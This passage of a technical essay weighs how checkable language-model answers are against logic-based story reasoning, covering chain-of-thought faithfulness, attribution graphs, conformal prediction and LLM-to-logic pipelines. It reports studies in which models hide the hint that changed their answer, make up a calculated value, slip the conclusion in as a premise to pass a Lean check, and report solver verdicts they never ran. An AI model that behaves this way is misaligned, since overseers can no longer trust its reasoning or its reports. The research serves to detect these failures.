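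The scores should separate wrong answers from missing ones. The version of the restaurant program in which every character has goals finds no answer set for the 11 restaurant-1.0 stories that have several customers, so it could answer questions about at most 29 of the 40 stories. The mixed version covers those 11 but would probably make mistakes on the six stories in which a waiter or another secondary character needs goals. These limits apply even with perfect translation. For the version with the man at the bar, the programmers would also have to exempt him from the rule against unplanned actions, as they did for the owner, before freezing the rules.

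A language model rarely fails to answer, but it may give different answers to the same question, so testers should ask each question several times and record how often the answers differ.

The new collection would have to be much larger than the old one. If a system got 20 of 22 exceptions right, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 71% to 99%. With 400 groups of four stories, the interval for the share of groups it gets entirely right would extend at most about five percentage points either way, narrow enough to detect any large difference between the two approaches.

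## What can be inspected in a language model's answer

A test might show that a language model answers restaurant questions more accurately than a logic-based program. It would not show why the model answered "no" for Nicole's free soup, or whether it would answer "no" in the next story about free soup. A logic-based program can provide a trace of how it reached its answer and, for a suitable class of stories, a theorem that covers the answer to the next story as well. If the 2018 remark is about checking rather than accuracy, it implies that statistical systems can provide neither a trace nor such a theorem.

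### Reasoning in writing

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For Nicole it might read: "The soup was on the house. She ordered nothing else. So she had nothing to pay." This looks like a trace, and researchers often treat it as one. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought present them as a way to make a model interpretable.

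A language model generates its reasoning steps token by token, as it does its answer, and nothing guarantees that the answer follows from those steps. In a logic program's trace, by contrast, a rule connects each line to the next.

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Unfaithful reasoning can be a good argument, with no false statements, that played no part in the result. Researchers test faithfulness indirectly because they can't simply read off what produced the answer.

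### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Did Nicole pay?" but answers "yes" when a researcher asks again and adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is "yes". The added sentence is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the change. If the model's written reasoning mentions only that customers normally pay, it leaves out this likely cause.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this experiment on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models changed their answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. The faithfulness rate, the share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the kinds of hint, the rate was lowest (35.5%) when the hint was presented as the model's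 own answer from an earlier conversation, and highest (79.4%) when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key.

These figures are less exact than they look because they depend on another language model's judgment of whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. For the same answers, the overall rate was 69.7% with one judge model and 82.6% with keyword rules combined with a panel of three other models.

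The results for a single model, DeepSeek-R1, vary even more. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a rate of 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained in written reasoning. Chen and colleagues reported 39% for DeepSeek-R1 later that year, and Young found 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may explain part of the gap.

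*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from Redwood Research, extends the test to thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All thirty sometimes switched to a wrong answer because of a hint, and the GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the hint. For the newest closed models, developers release only a summary of the reasoning, so an outsider can't tell whether the reasoning or the summary left out the hint.

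Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair was whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" to the question about the river, arguing that a place in the northern hemisphere can't be south of one in the southern. It also answered "no" to the reverse question in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example the paper prints, it argued instead that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense.

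Someone who saw only one of these answers might have no reason to object. The share of pairs with such a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. A different wording may also bring up different facts from the training data, so some of the contradictions may not be rationalisations. A logic-based program can't contradict itself in this way about whether Nicole paid, because it takes the answers to both versions of a question from the same answer sets.

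### Altering a step

Another test interferes with the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the written steps, the error should carry through to it. For the model Gemma-2-9B, they found:

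| Type of question | Accuracy without interference | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General and specialist knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In school mathematics, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the altered step, usually without mentioning it. That is good for accuracy, but it means the answer didn't depend on the step's content. The rows aren't quite comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators in the mathematics problems and inserted misleading sentences in the others. When they inserted such sentences in the mathematics problems too, the error still carried through in only 6.5% of cases.

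A leading model can answer the soup question easily. If the pattern holds for such models, the reasoning it writes for this question is the kind that constrains its answer least.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to each token. In two large models, they could read the final answer from the activations well before the written reasoning revealed it, especially on easy questions. Stopping the model at that point saved up to 80% of the tokens on the easier test, with similar accuracy.

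*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) replaces reasoning with meaningless filler tokens. With filler, Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 61.7% to 91.7% on one of two tasks, though selection effects may have influenced this result. Other models gained much less, and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on one task. The filler contains no argument, so readers can't see whatever extra computation it made possible.

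### What written reasoning is still good for

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a network's computation is parallel and spread out, so any account in words has to compress it. An account that leaves out a hint may therefore be incomplete without being a misrepresentation. People also shorten the traces of logic programs, but the full trace still exists, and a sceptic can ask for the missing lines.

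The strongest evidence for written reasoning comes from tasks that a model can't do without it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. In 21,272 runs, the clues were too complicated for the models to use without writing out steps. The reasoning plausibly omitted both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three of these runs.

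METR also had another language model read the reasoning and judge whether a clue had produced the answer. This second model caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It is useful for flagging answers, but its judgment of a single answer isn't conclusive. If one answer in 100 depended on a clue, roughly four in five flags would be false.

A reader can check a model's argument whether or not it caused the answer. Here, the reader can check whether the story supports the three sentences about the free soup and whether "nothing to pay" follows from them. If both are true, the reader has a good reason to believe the answer, just as a correct proof is a good reason to believe a result that its author first guessed.

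Faithfulness matters more for predicting the model's other answers and correcting its errors. A model that gives a sound argument about this soup may not use the same argument for another meal. If an answer is wrong, correcting the flawed sentence in the reasoning may not fix the cause of the error.

### Looking inside the network

Internal analysis tries to find the cause directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, analysed Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which they build as follows:

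1. They train a replacement model that imitates part of the network using 30 million features. A feature is a unit that often responds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas, and people label it by looking at texts that activate it.
2. For one prompt, they record the active features and how strongly each influences the others and the output. Wherever the imitation differs from the original, they add an error node to make up the difference.
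3. They remove the nodes with little influence and group features with similar meanings.
4. They suppress or swap features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin, as well as a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the output became "Sacramento", so the model did use an intermediate step about the state.

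The method can also expose unfaithful reasoning. In one prompt, a user asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and suggested that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated it. According to the graph, the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. Suppressing the features involved moved the response away from 0.8.

Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they found only a small part of the mechanism. Three kinds of gap remain:

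- The graph takes the network's attention patterns as given. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the graph may not explain how the network connects "it was on the house" with the soup.
- Nobody can interpret the error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work in which the parts people interpreted had a faithfulness score of only 0.21, and removing error nodes severely disrupted the model.
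- The graph normally includes only active features. If the free soup matters because it suppresses a feature for paying, the suppressed feature will be missing, much as xclingo leaves out conditions with `not`.

Scores for the graphs can look better than this. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports that, for two small models, about 80% of the influence on the output ran through features rather than error nodes. But *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that imitating a layer's output is different from replacing the whole model. A true replacement would have to explain the behaviour on its own and react to changes as the original does.

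Each graph also covers only one prompt. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studies how three models perform the simple task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. The part of the network responsible for the task changed systematically with the structure of the prompt. A graph for the story of Nicole's soup might therefore not apply to the same story worded differently. The logic-based program uses the same rules for both versions if they have the same logic form.

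### Changing the story and asking again

Editing a prompt can show which words an answer depends on, without access to the network's internals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use this method to investigate surprising answers in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 responses about the range of numbers returned by a short function whose parameters had the misleading names `max` and `min`. After the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error occurred in only one of 30 responses.

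The same method works for the soup example. If deleting the waitress's remark changes the answer from "no" to "yes", the answer depended on the remark. This test corresponds to deleting the owner's payment from the logic form and rerunning the solver.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether three tools that read activations could help another language model predict which edits would matter. None did better than the transcript alone. Attribution graphs weren't among the tools, so the result doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a reason not to judge an explanation by how plausible it sounds.

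Editing the story shows which words affect the answer, but not the assumption that connects them to it. A "no" that depends on "on the house" might come from something like the rule that free things need no payment, or from a cruder association between the phrase and not paying. Changing the free item from soup to bread would distinguish the two. Testing each further explanation takes another edit, whereas a person can read the rule in the knowledge base.

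### What a perfect test score guarantees

Suppose a model answers 1,000 independent questions without an error. If its true error rate is p, the probability of such a result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

If the true rate were any higher, a perfect score would have had less than a 5% chance. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions:

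| Questions answered without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

This guarantee requires no knowledge of how the model works, but it applies only to questions from the same source as the test. If 5% of the restaurant stories contain an exception such as a free meal, a test of 1,000 stories includes about 50 with exceptions. The bound for exceptions alone is then 5.8%, and there is no bound for a new kind of exception.

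The questions must also be independent. With 100 questions about each of ten stories, one misread story could make all 100 answers about it wrong, so the 1,000 questions provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones would. If the developer updates the model, the test has to be repeated.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a model that makes mistakes. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. Take a model that assigns probabilities to "yes", "no" and "the story leaves it open":

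1. Collect 99 questions with known answers. For each, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so a high score means a bad miss.
2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new question, return every answer with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives "no" 62%, "yes" 33% and "open" 5%, the set is {no, yes}. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set includes the right answer. This guarantee requires the questions to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) states the same guarantee for language models that answer questions.

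A set of answers can satisfy the coverage guarantee and still be useless. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports coverage within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But at the 90% level, one of the two models, Jais, returned every option for 55% of the English questions and 67% of the Arabic ones. The other, Qwen, returned smaller sets, but its single-answer sets were right only 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic.

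This doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the 90% is an average over all questions. A method could reach it and still fail on every question involving a free meal. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that comes closer to the target within each category. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) notes that exact coverage for individual questions generally can't be guaranteed without making the sets uninformative.

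Free text is also hard to check because many different sentences can express the same answer. Some methods therefore use a looser test than correctness, such as whether the response implies the reference answer. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests may accept incomplete or misleading responses, which makes the guarantee weaker evidence that a response is true.

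### Why not prove something about the network?

A neural network is a mathematical function, so one can prove theorems about it. A typical theorem about an image classifier is that altering a picture by less than a certain amount will not change its label. Such a theorem is possible because the permitted alterations and the desired result are both defined exactly.

For Nicole, the theorem would have to be that the model answers "no" for every English story in which the customer's meal is free. Somebody would first have to define formally which strings of characters are such stories. The definition would have to include stories with phrases like "it's on the house" and "the manager tore up the bill", and exclude a story in which only the bread is free. A formal procedure that could sort stories this way could already answer the question.

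The size of the network is a further problem, but even a much faster verifier wouldn't supply the missing definition.

The logic pipeline has the same problem at its input, because no formal definition establishes that `pay(owner, b)` is the right translation of "it was on the house". The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds no current system with a verified way to turn ambiguous language into a correct and complete specification across open-ended domains.

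*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) is meant to catch bad formalisations by translating them back into plain English. One language model translates the formal statement without seeing the original text, and another judges whether the two versions match. For the soup, the second model would have to compare "the owner paid the bill" with "it was on the house". This could expose a dropped remark or a mistaken `miso_soup`, but it substitutes a fallible judgment for the missing proof.

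### How far "cannot" holds

Taken literally, "cannot" is too strong. A finite text-question class might consist of one fixed wording of the free soup story with 200 possible names and 100 possible dishes. Someone who has a copy of the model and makes its output repeatable can run all 20,000 stories and check each answer. If all the answers are right, this proves by exhaustion that the model is correct for the class.

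Such a proof holds only while the model stays the same, and it may be impossible to get for a model that runs on somebody else's servers. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that outputs from some hosted models varied widely even at the setting meant to make them repeatable. The bigger limitation is that 20,000 correct answers don't prove the model will be right on a wording that wasn't tested. The induction for the five-rule program covered infinitely many stories because a few readable rules determine every answer. Nobody has a comparable description of how a large language model answers questions about restaurants.

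The claim that a language model's answer cannot be traced is only partly true. Editing the story can show that an answer depends on the waitress's remark, and the model's written reasoning can provide an argument worth checking. In favourable cases, an attribution graph with interventions can confirm an intermediate step. None of these methods provides a complete chain of readable premises that is known to have produced the answer.

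The logic pipeline has no complete guarantee for ordinary English either. Its advantage is that a reader who accepts the logic form can follow every step from there to "Nicole did not pay". A language model's computation has no comparable point from which a reader could start checking.

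## Pipelines in which a language model writes the facts or the rules

A language model can translate the story into a logic form instead of answering directly. The model handles English well, including idioms like "on the house" that a role labeller can't interpret. A solver then computes the answer from the logic form and a knowledge base, and a reader can follow the solver's steps from those inputs line by line.

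The model can also write the knowledge base. This saves most of the labour that went into the 2018 restaurant program, but then nobody thinks through the rules before the solver uses them.

### Facts from the model, rules from people

*Reliable Natural Language Understanding with Large Language Models and Answer Set Programming* (Rajasekharan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes STAR, an early system of this kind. One of its tests uses questions about everyday physics. In one question, a toy car rolls further on a wooden floor than on a thick carpet, and the system must say which surface has more resistance. GPT-3 translates the observation into `obs(distance, higher, world1)`, where `world1` is the wooden floor. Handwritten rules record which properties rise and fall together, and s(CASP) derives from them that friction is higher on the carpet.

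The smaller of two GPT-3 models answered 63.5% of the test questions correctly by itself and 85.2% when it only translated the text and a solver did the reasoning. The larger model scored 90.5% either way. The solver made up for the smaller model's weak reasoning. It didn't improve the larger model's accuracy, but it did make mistakes easier to diagnose. Rajasekharan and colleagues read the facts and found that the model had sometimes written `smoke` where the rules only covered `heat`.

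In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) gave GPT-3 a few examples of translated sentences and combined its output with handwritten ASP modules. On the bAbI tasks, GPT-3 averaged 80.3% when it answered directly, 86.2% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 99.99% when it only translated. The gap was widest for finding a route between rooms, at 21%, 28.7% and 100%. The combined system also scored 99.8% on the task about handing over objects, where Text2ALM had scored 22% because of mistranslations.

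These gains were measured on models that developers have long since replaced. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison, using logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% with written reasoning alone and 95.4% with a pipeline that translated each puzzle ten times and ran a solver. The same pipeline raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 83.0% to 93.8%. For the strongest models, the main reason to add a solver may be that people can check the result, since there is little accuracy left to gain.

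### Learning rules from wrong answers

Both systems from 2023 need people to write the rules. LLM2LAS, the system in *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets*, learns them from stories with known answers. It uses the model Llama 3.3 to translate each sentence, then converts the result into the event calculus, a notation for actions and fluents. The form of the sentence determines the predicate:

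| Sentence | Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A statement with "be" | `initiatedAt` | A fluent starts to hold |
| A negated statement with "be" | `terminatedAt` | A fluent stops holding |
| Any other statement | `happensAt` | An event occurs |
| A question | `holdsAt` | Does the fluent hold? |

The time is the sentence's position in the story, so flashbacks cause the same trouble as they do with parser-based translation.

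Suppose Daniel goes to the kitchen and then to the bedroom, and the question is where he is. The logic form contains two events:

```
happensAt(go_to(daniel, kitchen), 1).
happensAt(go_to(daniel, bedroom), 2).
```

At first the system has only rules for inertia. Nothing connects going to a place with being there, so it can't give the right answer, "bedroom". The failure triggers ILASP, a program that learns ASP rules. ILASP receives the story as an example with two requirements: at time 3, Daniel must be in the bedroom and must not be in the kitchen. It then searches a space of permitted rules for the shortest set that meets them. These two rules would do:

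```
initiatedAt(be(P, L), T)  :- happensAt(go_to(P, L), T).
terminatedAt(be(P, L), T) :- happensAt(go_to(P, M), T),
                             holdsAt(be(P, L), T).
```

Going to a place puts a person there and ends their stay wherever they were. One story isn't enough to learn this, because a shorter rule, that every stay ends after one step, also fits it. To reject that rule, the learner needs another story, such as one in which Daniel stays in the bedroom while Mary walks to the garden. It gets such a story each time it answers wrongly during training.

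With up to 1,000 training examples per task, LLM2LAS learned rules for 15 of the 20 bAbI tasks without help and answered all their test questions correctly. For two more tasks, the researchers supplied a rule for counting, which raised accuracy to 100%, and simplified the learning problem for relative positions, which raised it to 97.8%. Three tasks remained unsolved. Two of them require the system to learn several unstated notions at once, for example that someone who has received a gift now possesses it. The paper lists difficulty with unstated notions as a general weakness of the approach.

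The paper doesn't report how Llama 3.3 does on the same questions without the solver. It compares LLM2LAS only with other logic-based systems, including the one by Yang and colleagues. The closest available comparison is the 80% and 86% that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-3 alone, but GPT-3 is a different and older model, so it is unclear how much of LLM2LAS's accuracy is due to the learned rules.

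For restaurant stories, the choice of training examples would determine what the system concludes about Nicole. If the customer pays in every training story, the shortest adequate rule is probably that whoever eats pays. If one training story included a free meal, that rule would give a wrong answer and the system would search for an exception. If the first free meal appears after training, the system gives the wrong answer and learns nothing from it. A person could at least read the learned rule beforehand and notice the missing exception.

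### A whole rule set from an empty file

A language model can also write all the rules itself. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, tested nine models on questions about pictures and videos. Each model started with an empty file and had an hour to write a complete set of ASP rules. It could read 100 training examples, run the solver on them and revise the rules any number of times. The researchers then scored the finished rules on 200 questions the model hadn't seen.

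They used three collections: CLEVR, with computer-generated scenes of simple objects; GQA, with photographs; and CLEVRER, with short videos of colliding objects. These are the average scores over three runs, without any example rules from other collections:

| Author of the rules | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
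| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 58.3% |
| qwen3.6-27b | 42.2% | 85.0% | 39.8% |
| qwen3.5-9b | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 100% | 77.5% | no rules available |

Five of the nine models wrote better rules for GQA than people had. Across the three collections, the two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro made few errors, and most of these were wrong answers rather than missing ones. When GPT-5's rules for GQA failed, they mostly produced no answer, which is easier to notice than a wrong one. Access to the solver didn't help GPT-5 on GQA, where it scored 50.2% when it wrote the rules in a single attempt without running them.

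The result matters for stories because Inclezan and colleagues had to assume that somebody would one day build a broad knowledge base, and writing rules for a new domain, such as visits to the dentist, now looks like much less work. The procedure also tests the rules on questions their author can't see, which was never done for the restaurant rules. If a rule set answers all 200 test questions correctly, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1.5% for questions from the same source.

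Other parts of the result don't carry over to stories. The models wrote only the rules. The collections' annotations supplied the facts about each picture and a formal version of each question, so the experiments didn't test translation from English. The annotations also leave much less unstated than a story does. Under the handwritten rules for GQA, the answer to "Is the frisbee yellow?" is "no" whenever "yes" can't be derived, which is reasonable if the annotations list the frisbee's colour. In the ordinary soup story, the same convention would give "no" for "Did Nicole pay?" unless other rules supplied the payment. CLEVRER comes closer to stories because some of its questions are about events that haven't happened yet or would have happened under other conditions, but its videos contain no characters with goals.

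Reading the rules can also take longer when a model writes them. For GQA, people wrote 57 rules, while Sonnet averaged 175 and Opus 343, so a reader checking what Opus's rules assume has six times as many rules to read.

### What a reader can still check

A solver treats a rule the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it, so each answer set can still be rechecked and each conclusion still has a trace. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean likewise checks any proof written in its formal language, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote it.

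What changes is which premises still need a human judgment, and how often:

| Arrangement | To compare with each story | To judge once per domain | Could a theorem cover future stories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes facts, people write rules | facts | the people's rules | yes, starting from the logic form |
| People write facts, model writes rules in advance | facts | the model's rules | yes, starting from the logic form |
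| Model writes both, rules in advance | facts | the model's rules | yes, starting from the logic form |
| Model writes both anew for each story | facts and rules | nothing | no |

The last arrangement, in which the model writes new rules for each story, weakens checking the most. A theorem about one story's rules doesn't apply to the next story. The model can also fit the rules to the answer it would give without them. If that answer is that Nicole paid, the model can write a rule that implies she paid, and that rule will appear in the trace as the justification.

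*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this behaviour on 303 problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The models had to translate each problem into Lean and then prove or refute the conclusion. When they did both steps in one pass, the paper found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they had no proof, even when the prompt pushed them towards a particular answer.

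In a second setup, the model translated the premises first and then had to write a proof without changing the translation, but GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 attempts. Kim and colleagues used another language model to classify 105 of these, and GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as a premise in 59 of them. Lean accepts such a proof because every statement follows from itself. A line-by-line comparison with the original translation reveals the added premise.

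DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation at the second step. Its mistakes were already in the translation, so comparing the two versions could not reveal them. In one single-pass attempt, it translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge missed the error.

A pipeline can prevent the first kind of tampering if an ordinary program, rather than the language model, combines the facts with the fixed rules and runs the solver. The program should also read the result directly from the solver. In a legal reasoning test, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found models that reported a solver's verdict without running it. In those cases, the models reported that a conclusion followed or was contradicted, but the real solver found neither.

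### The bread on the house

None of this protects against a wrong fact in the logic form. Take a variant of the soup story:

> Nicole went to a vegetarian restaurant and ordered lentil soup. The waitress brought the soup and told her that the bread was on the house. Nicole enjoyed the soup and left.

Nicole paid for her soup. But the 2018 knowledge base has one dish, one bill and no bread. A language model that has to express the waitress's remark in this vocabulary might write the same fact that Inclezan and colleagues used for the free soup:

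```
st_hpd(pay(owner, b), true, 2).
```

If the other facts are also the same, the solver can't distinguish the two stories. It returns the seven answer sets for the free soup, with the answer "no" in each. In plain English, the trace runs:

1. The owner paid the bill after Nicole ordered (text).
2. The bill stayed paid while she ate (default).
3. She was therefore done with payment (rule).
4. She therefore stopped the payment sub-activity before paying (rule).
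5. She did not pay at any step (default).

Lines 2 to 5 follow correctly from line 1 and the knowledge base. Line 1 is false, but its label suggests that it came from the story, so someone who sees only the trace has no reason to doubt it. Because line 1 reads naturally, the error is harder to notice than LTH's misreading of "Fred handed the football to Bill".

Nobody has measured how often current models make this mistake, and a leading model might well avoid it. The mistake is still a useful test of the proposed remedies because it breaks no rule of grammar or logic.

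### What the solver's feedback can repair

The easiest remedy is to return the solver's error messages to the model and let it try again, which works well for syntax. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) uses a theorem prover's messages to find missing brackets and mismatched types, and gives the model up to five rounds to fix them. It also checks whether the translated premises contradict each other by having the prover try to derive a falsehood from them. But the paper notes that a premise with the wrong quantifier, such as "all" instead of "some", may still yield a proof. The fact about the owner passes all such checks because it is well formed and consistent with the rest of the story.

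A solver can also count the answer sets of a translation. *A Solver-in-the-Loop Framework for Improving LLMs on Answer Set Programming* (Schrader, Lange and colleagues, 2025) uses this count to choose between translations of logic puzzles. The model writes several candidate encodings for each clue. An encoding with M answer sets scores 1/M, with deductions for errors, contradictions or far too many answer sets, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This suits puzzles, because their clues should narrow the possibilities to a single solution.

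For stories, the same score would favor translations that add details missing from the text. The free soup story has seven answer sets because the text doesn't specify exactly when payment happens. A translation with an invented time of payment would have only one answer set and score seven times as high.

Ni and colleagues combine the solver's feedback with several independent translations. Their system has the model draft 20 plans for translating a puzzle and write a program from each. It discards programs that leave no possible answer or more than one, then takes the most common answer among the rest. With GPT-4, taking the most common answer without discarding any programs got 45.1% of the law school questions right. Discarding first raised this to 78.4%. Going from 10 to 20 translations without discarding added less than one percentage point, so the improvement came mainly from the discarding.

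Even so, about one answer in seven was wrong among the questions for which at least one program was kept. Discarding programs this way also relies on each question having exactly one right option. In the miso story, the correct answer to whether the waitress requested lentil soup is "maybe", because she requests it in one answer set and not in the other. A filter that required a single answer would discard every correct translation and keep any that wrongly gave a definite yes or no.

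Comparing several translations could still help in the bread example. Some might record a payment by the owner and lead to the answer "no", while others might leave out the remark and lead to "yes". This disagreement would alert a reviewer. But if all 20 translations came from the same model with the same vocabulary, they could easily share the mistake, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent translations.

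### Translating back into English

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) checks a translation from English into logic by reversing it. A language model translates a sentence into logic, translates the result back into English without seeing the original, and then translates that English into logic. A solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they aren't, a model decides which of the three steps lost the meaning and repairs that step.

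They tested the method on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two versions agreed on 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repair, agreement was 79% to 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step. When Claude was used to find it instead, agreement for GPT-5.2's translations rose to 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law.

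Agreement isn't the same as a correct translation, so one of the researchers compared 25 of Claude's translations with the original rules, without knowing which had passed:

| Result of the round trip | Translations | Faithful | One detail wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 |

The difference is in the right direction, but with such small numbers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Eight of the 11 translations that failed the check were also false alarms, because they were faithful.

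The bread story shows why a wrong translation can pass. The fact about the owner becomes "The owner paid the bill", and that sentence turns back into the same fact. The two logical versions match because the mistake happened before either comparison began. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that omissions can go unnoticed for the same reason, since later translations cannot restore a condition that the first one dropped.

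The back-translation is still useful if a person or a model compares it with the original sentence. Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model do this, and it flagged about 16% of the translations that passed the solver's check as having changed the meaning. They consider this measure noisy, especially for legal text.

Some of the rules that repeated repairs failed to fix were exceptions. When a legal rule suspended an obligation, the English back-translation sometimes turned the exception into a positive statement, and the next translation reversed its meaning. "On the house" is also an exception to an obligation, so the facts that matter most for Nicole may be among the hardest to translate this way.

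### A fixed vocabulary

Most of these systems give the model a list of predicates it may use. The bAbI prompts, for instance, list a few actions such as picking up, dropping and going. An ordinary program can then reject any predicate not on the list, including the `smoke` predicate that spoiled some of STAR's answers.

But a model that lacks the right predicate may choose the nearest one. Amrollahi and colleagues gave their models a vocabulary of nearly 200 predicates for each area of law. Missing predicates were still one of the four recurring problems among the 26 rules that no repair method fixed, because the two translations used different substitutes. The payment by the owner is such a substitute. The 2018 vocabulary has no way to record that something is free, so even its designers had to express a free soup as a payment.

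With a predicate for what the waitress said, the translator could record her remark about the bread and leave its effect on the bill to the knowledge base. Letting the model mark a sentence as untranslatable would also help, because the program could then withhold its answer or ask a person instead of reasoning from the closest available fact.

A stricter approach is to have the model rewrite the story in a controlled language, like the one Todorova designed for MQA, which a conventional program can translate unambiguously into logic. The risky step would then be the rewrite from English into simpler English, which a reviewer could check without knowing logic. The model might still wrongly rewrite "the bread was on the house" as "the owner paid the bill", but anyone who compared the two sentences could see the error.

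### People reading the facts

Human review is the only one of these remedies that relies on a reader's own understanding to compare the facts with the story, but it is also the least measured. None of these studies planted translation errors and counted how many a reviewer caught. In the Texas study, the reviewer and the system agreed on which step had lost the meaning in 7 of 11 cases, but the reviewer was trained in formal methods and had helped invent the method.

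There is some evidence that readable facts help people find mistakes. Yang and colleagues' system disagreed with the expected answer on only two bAbI questions, both of which they found to be ambiguous. They also found many errors, which they describe as hard to detect by hand, in a collection of questions about family relationships.

Reviewers should start with the story and check that the facts cover each sentence. If they read only the facts, they will notice a strange fact but may miss one that was left out. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) inspected every translated step of a model's proofs and found that the translations sometimes left out conditions established earlier.

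At two minutes per story, reviewing 1,000 stories would take about 33 hours. Disagreements between translations and failed round trips can help decide which stories to review first. They can't show that the other stories were translated correctly, because a mistake that the translations share, such as the owner's payment, causes neither. A reviewer who saw "The owner paid the bill" next to "the bread was on the house" would probably reject the payment within seconds.
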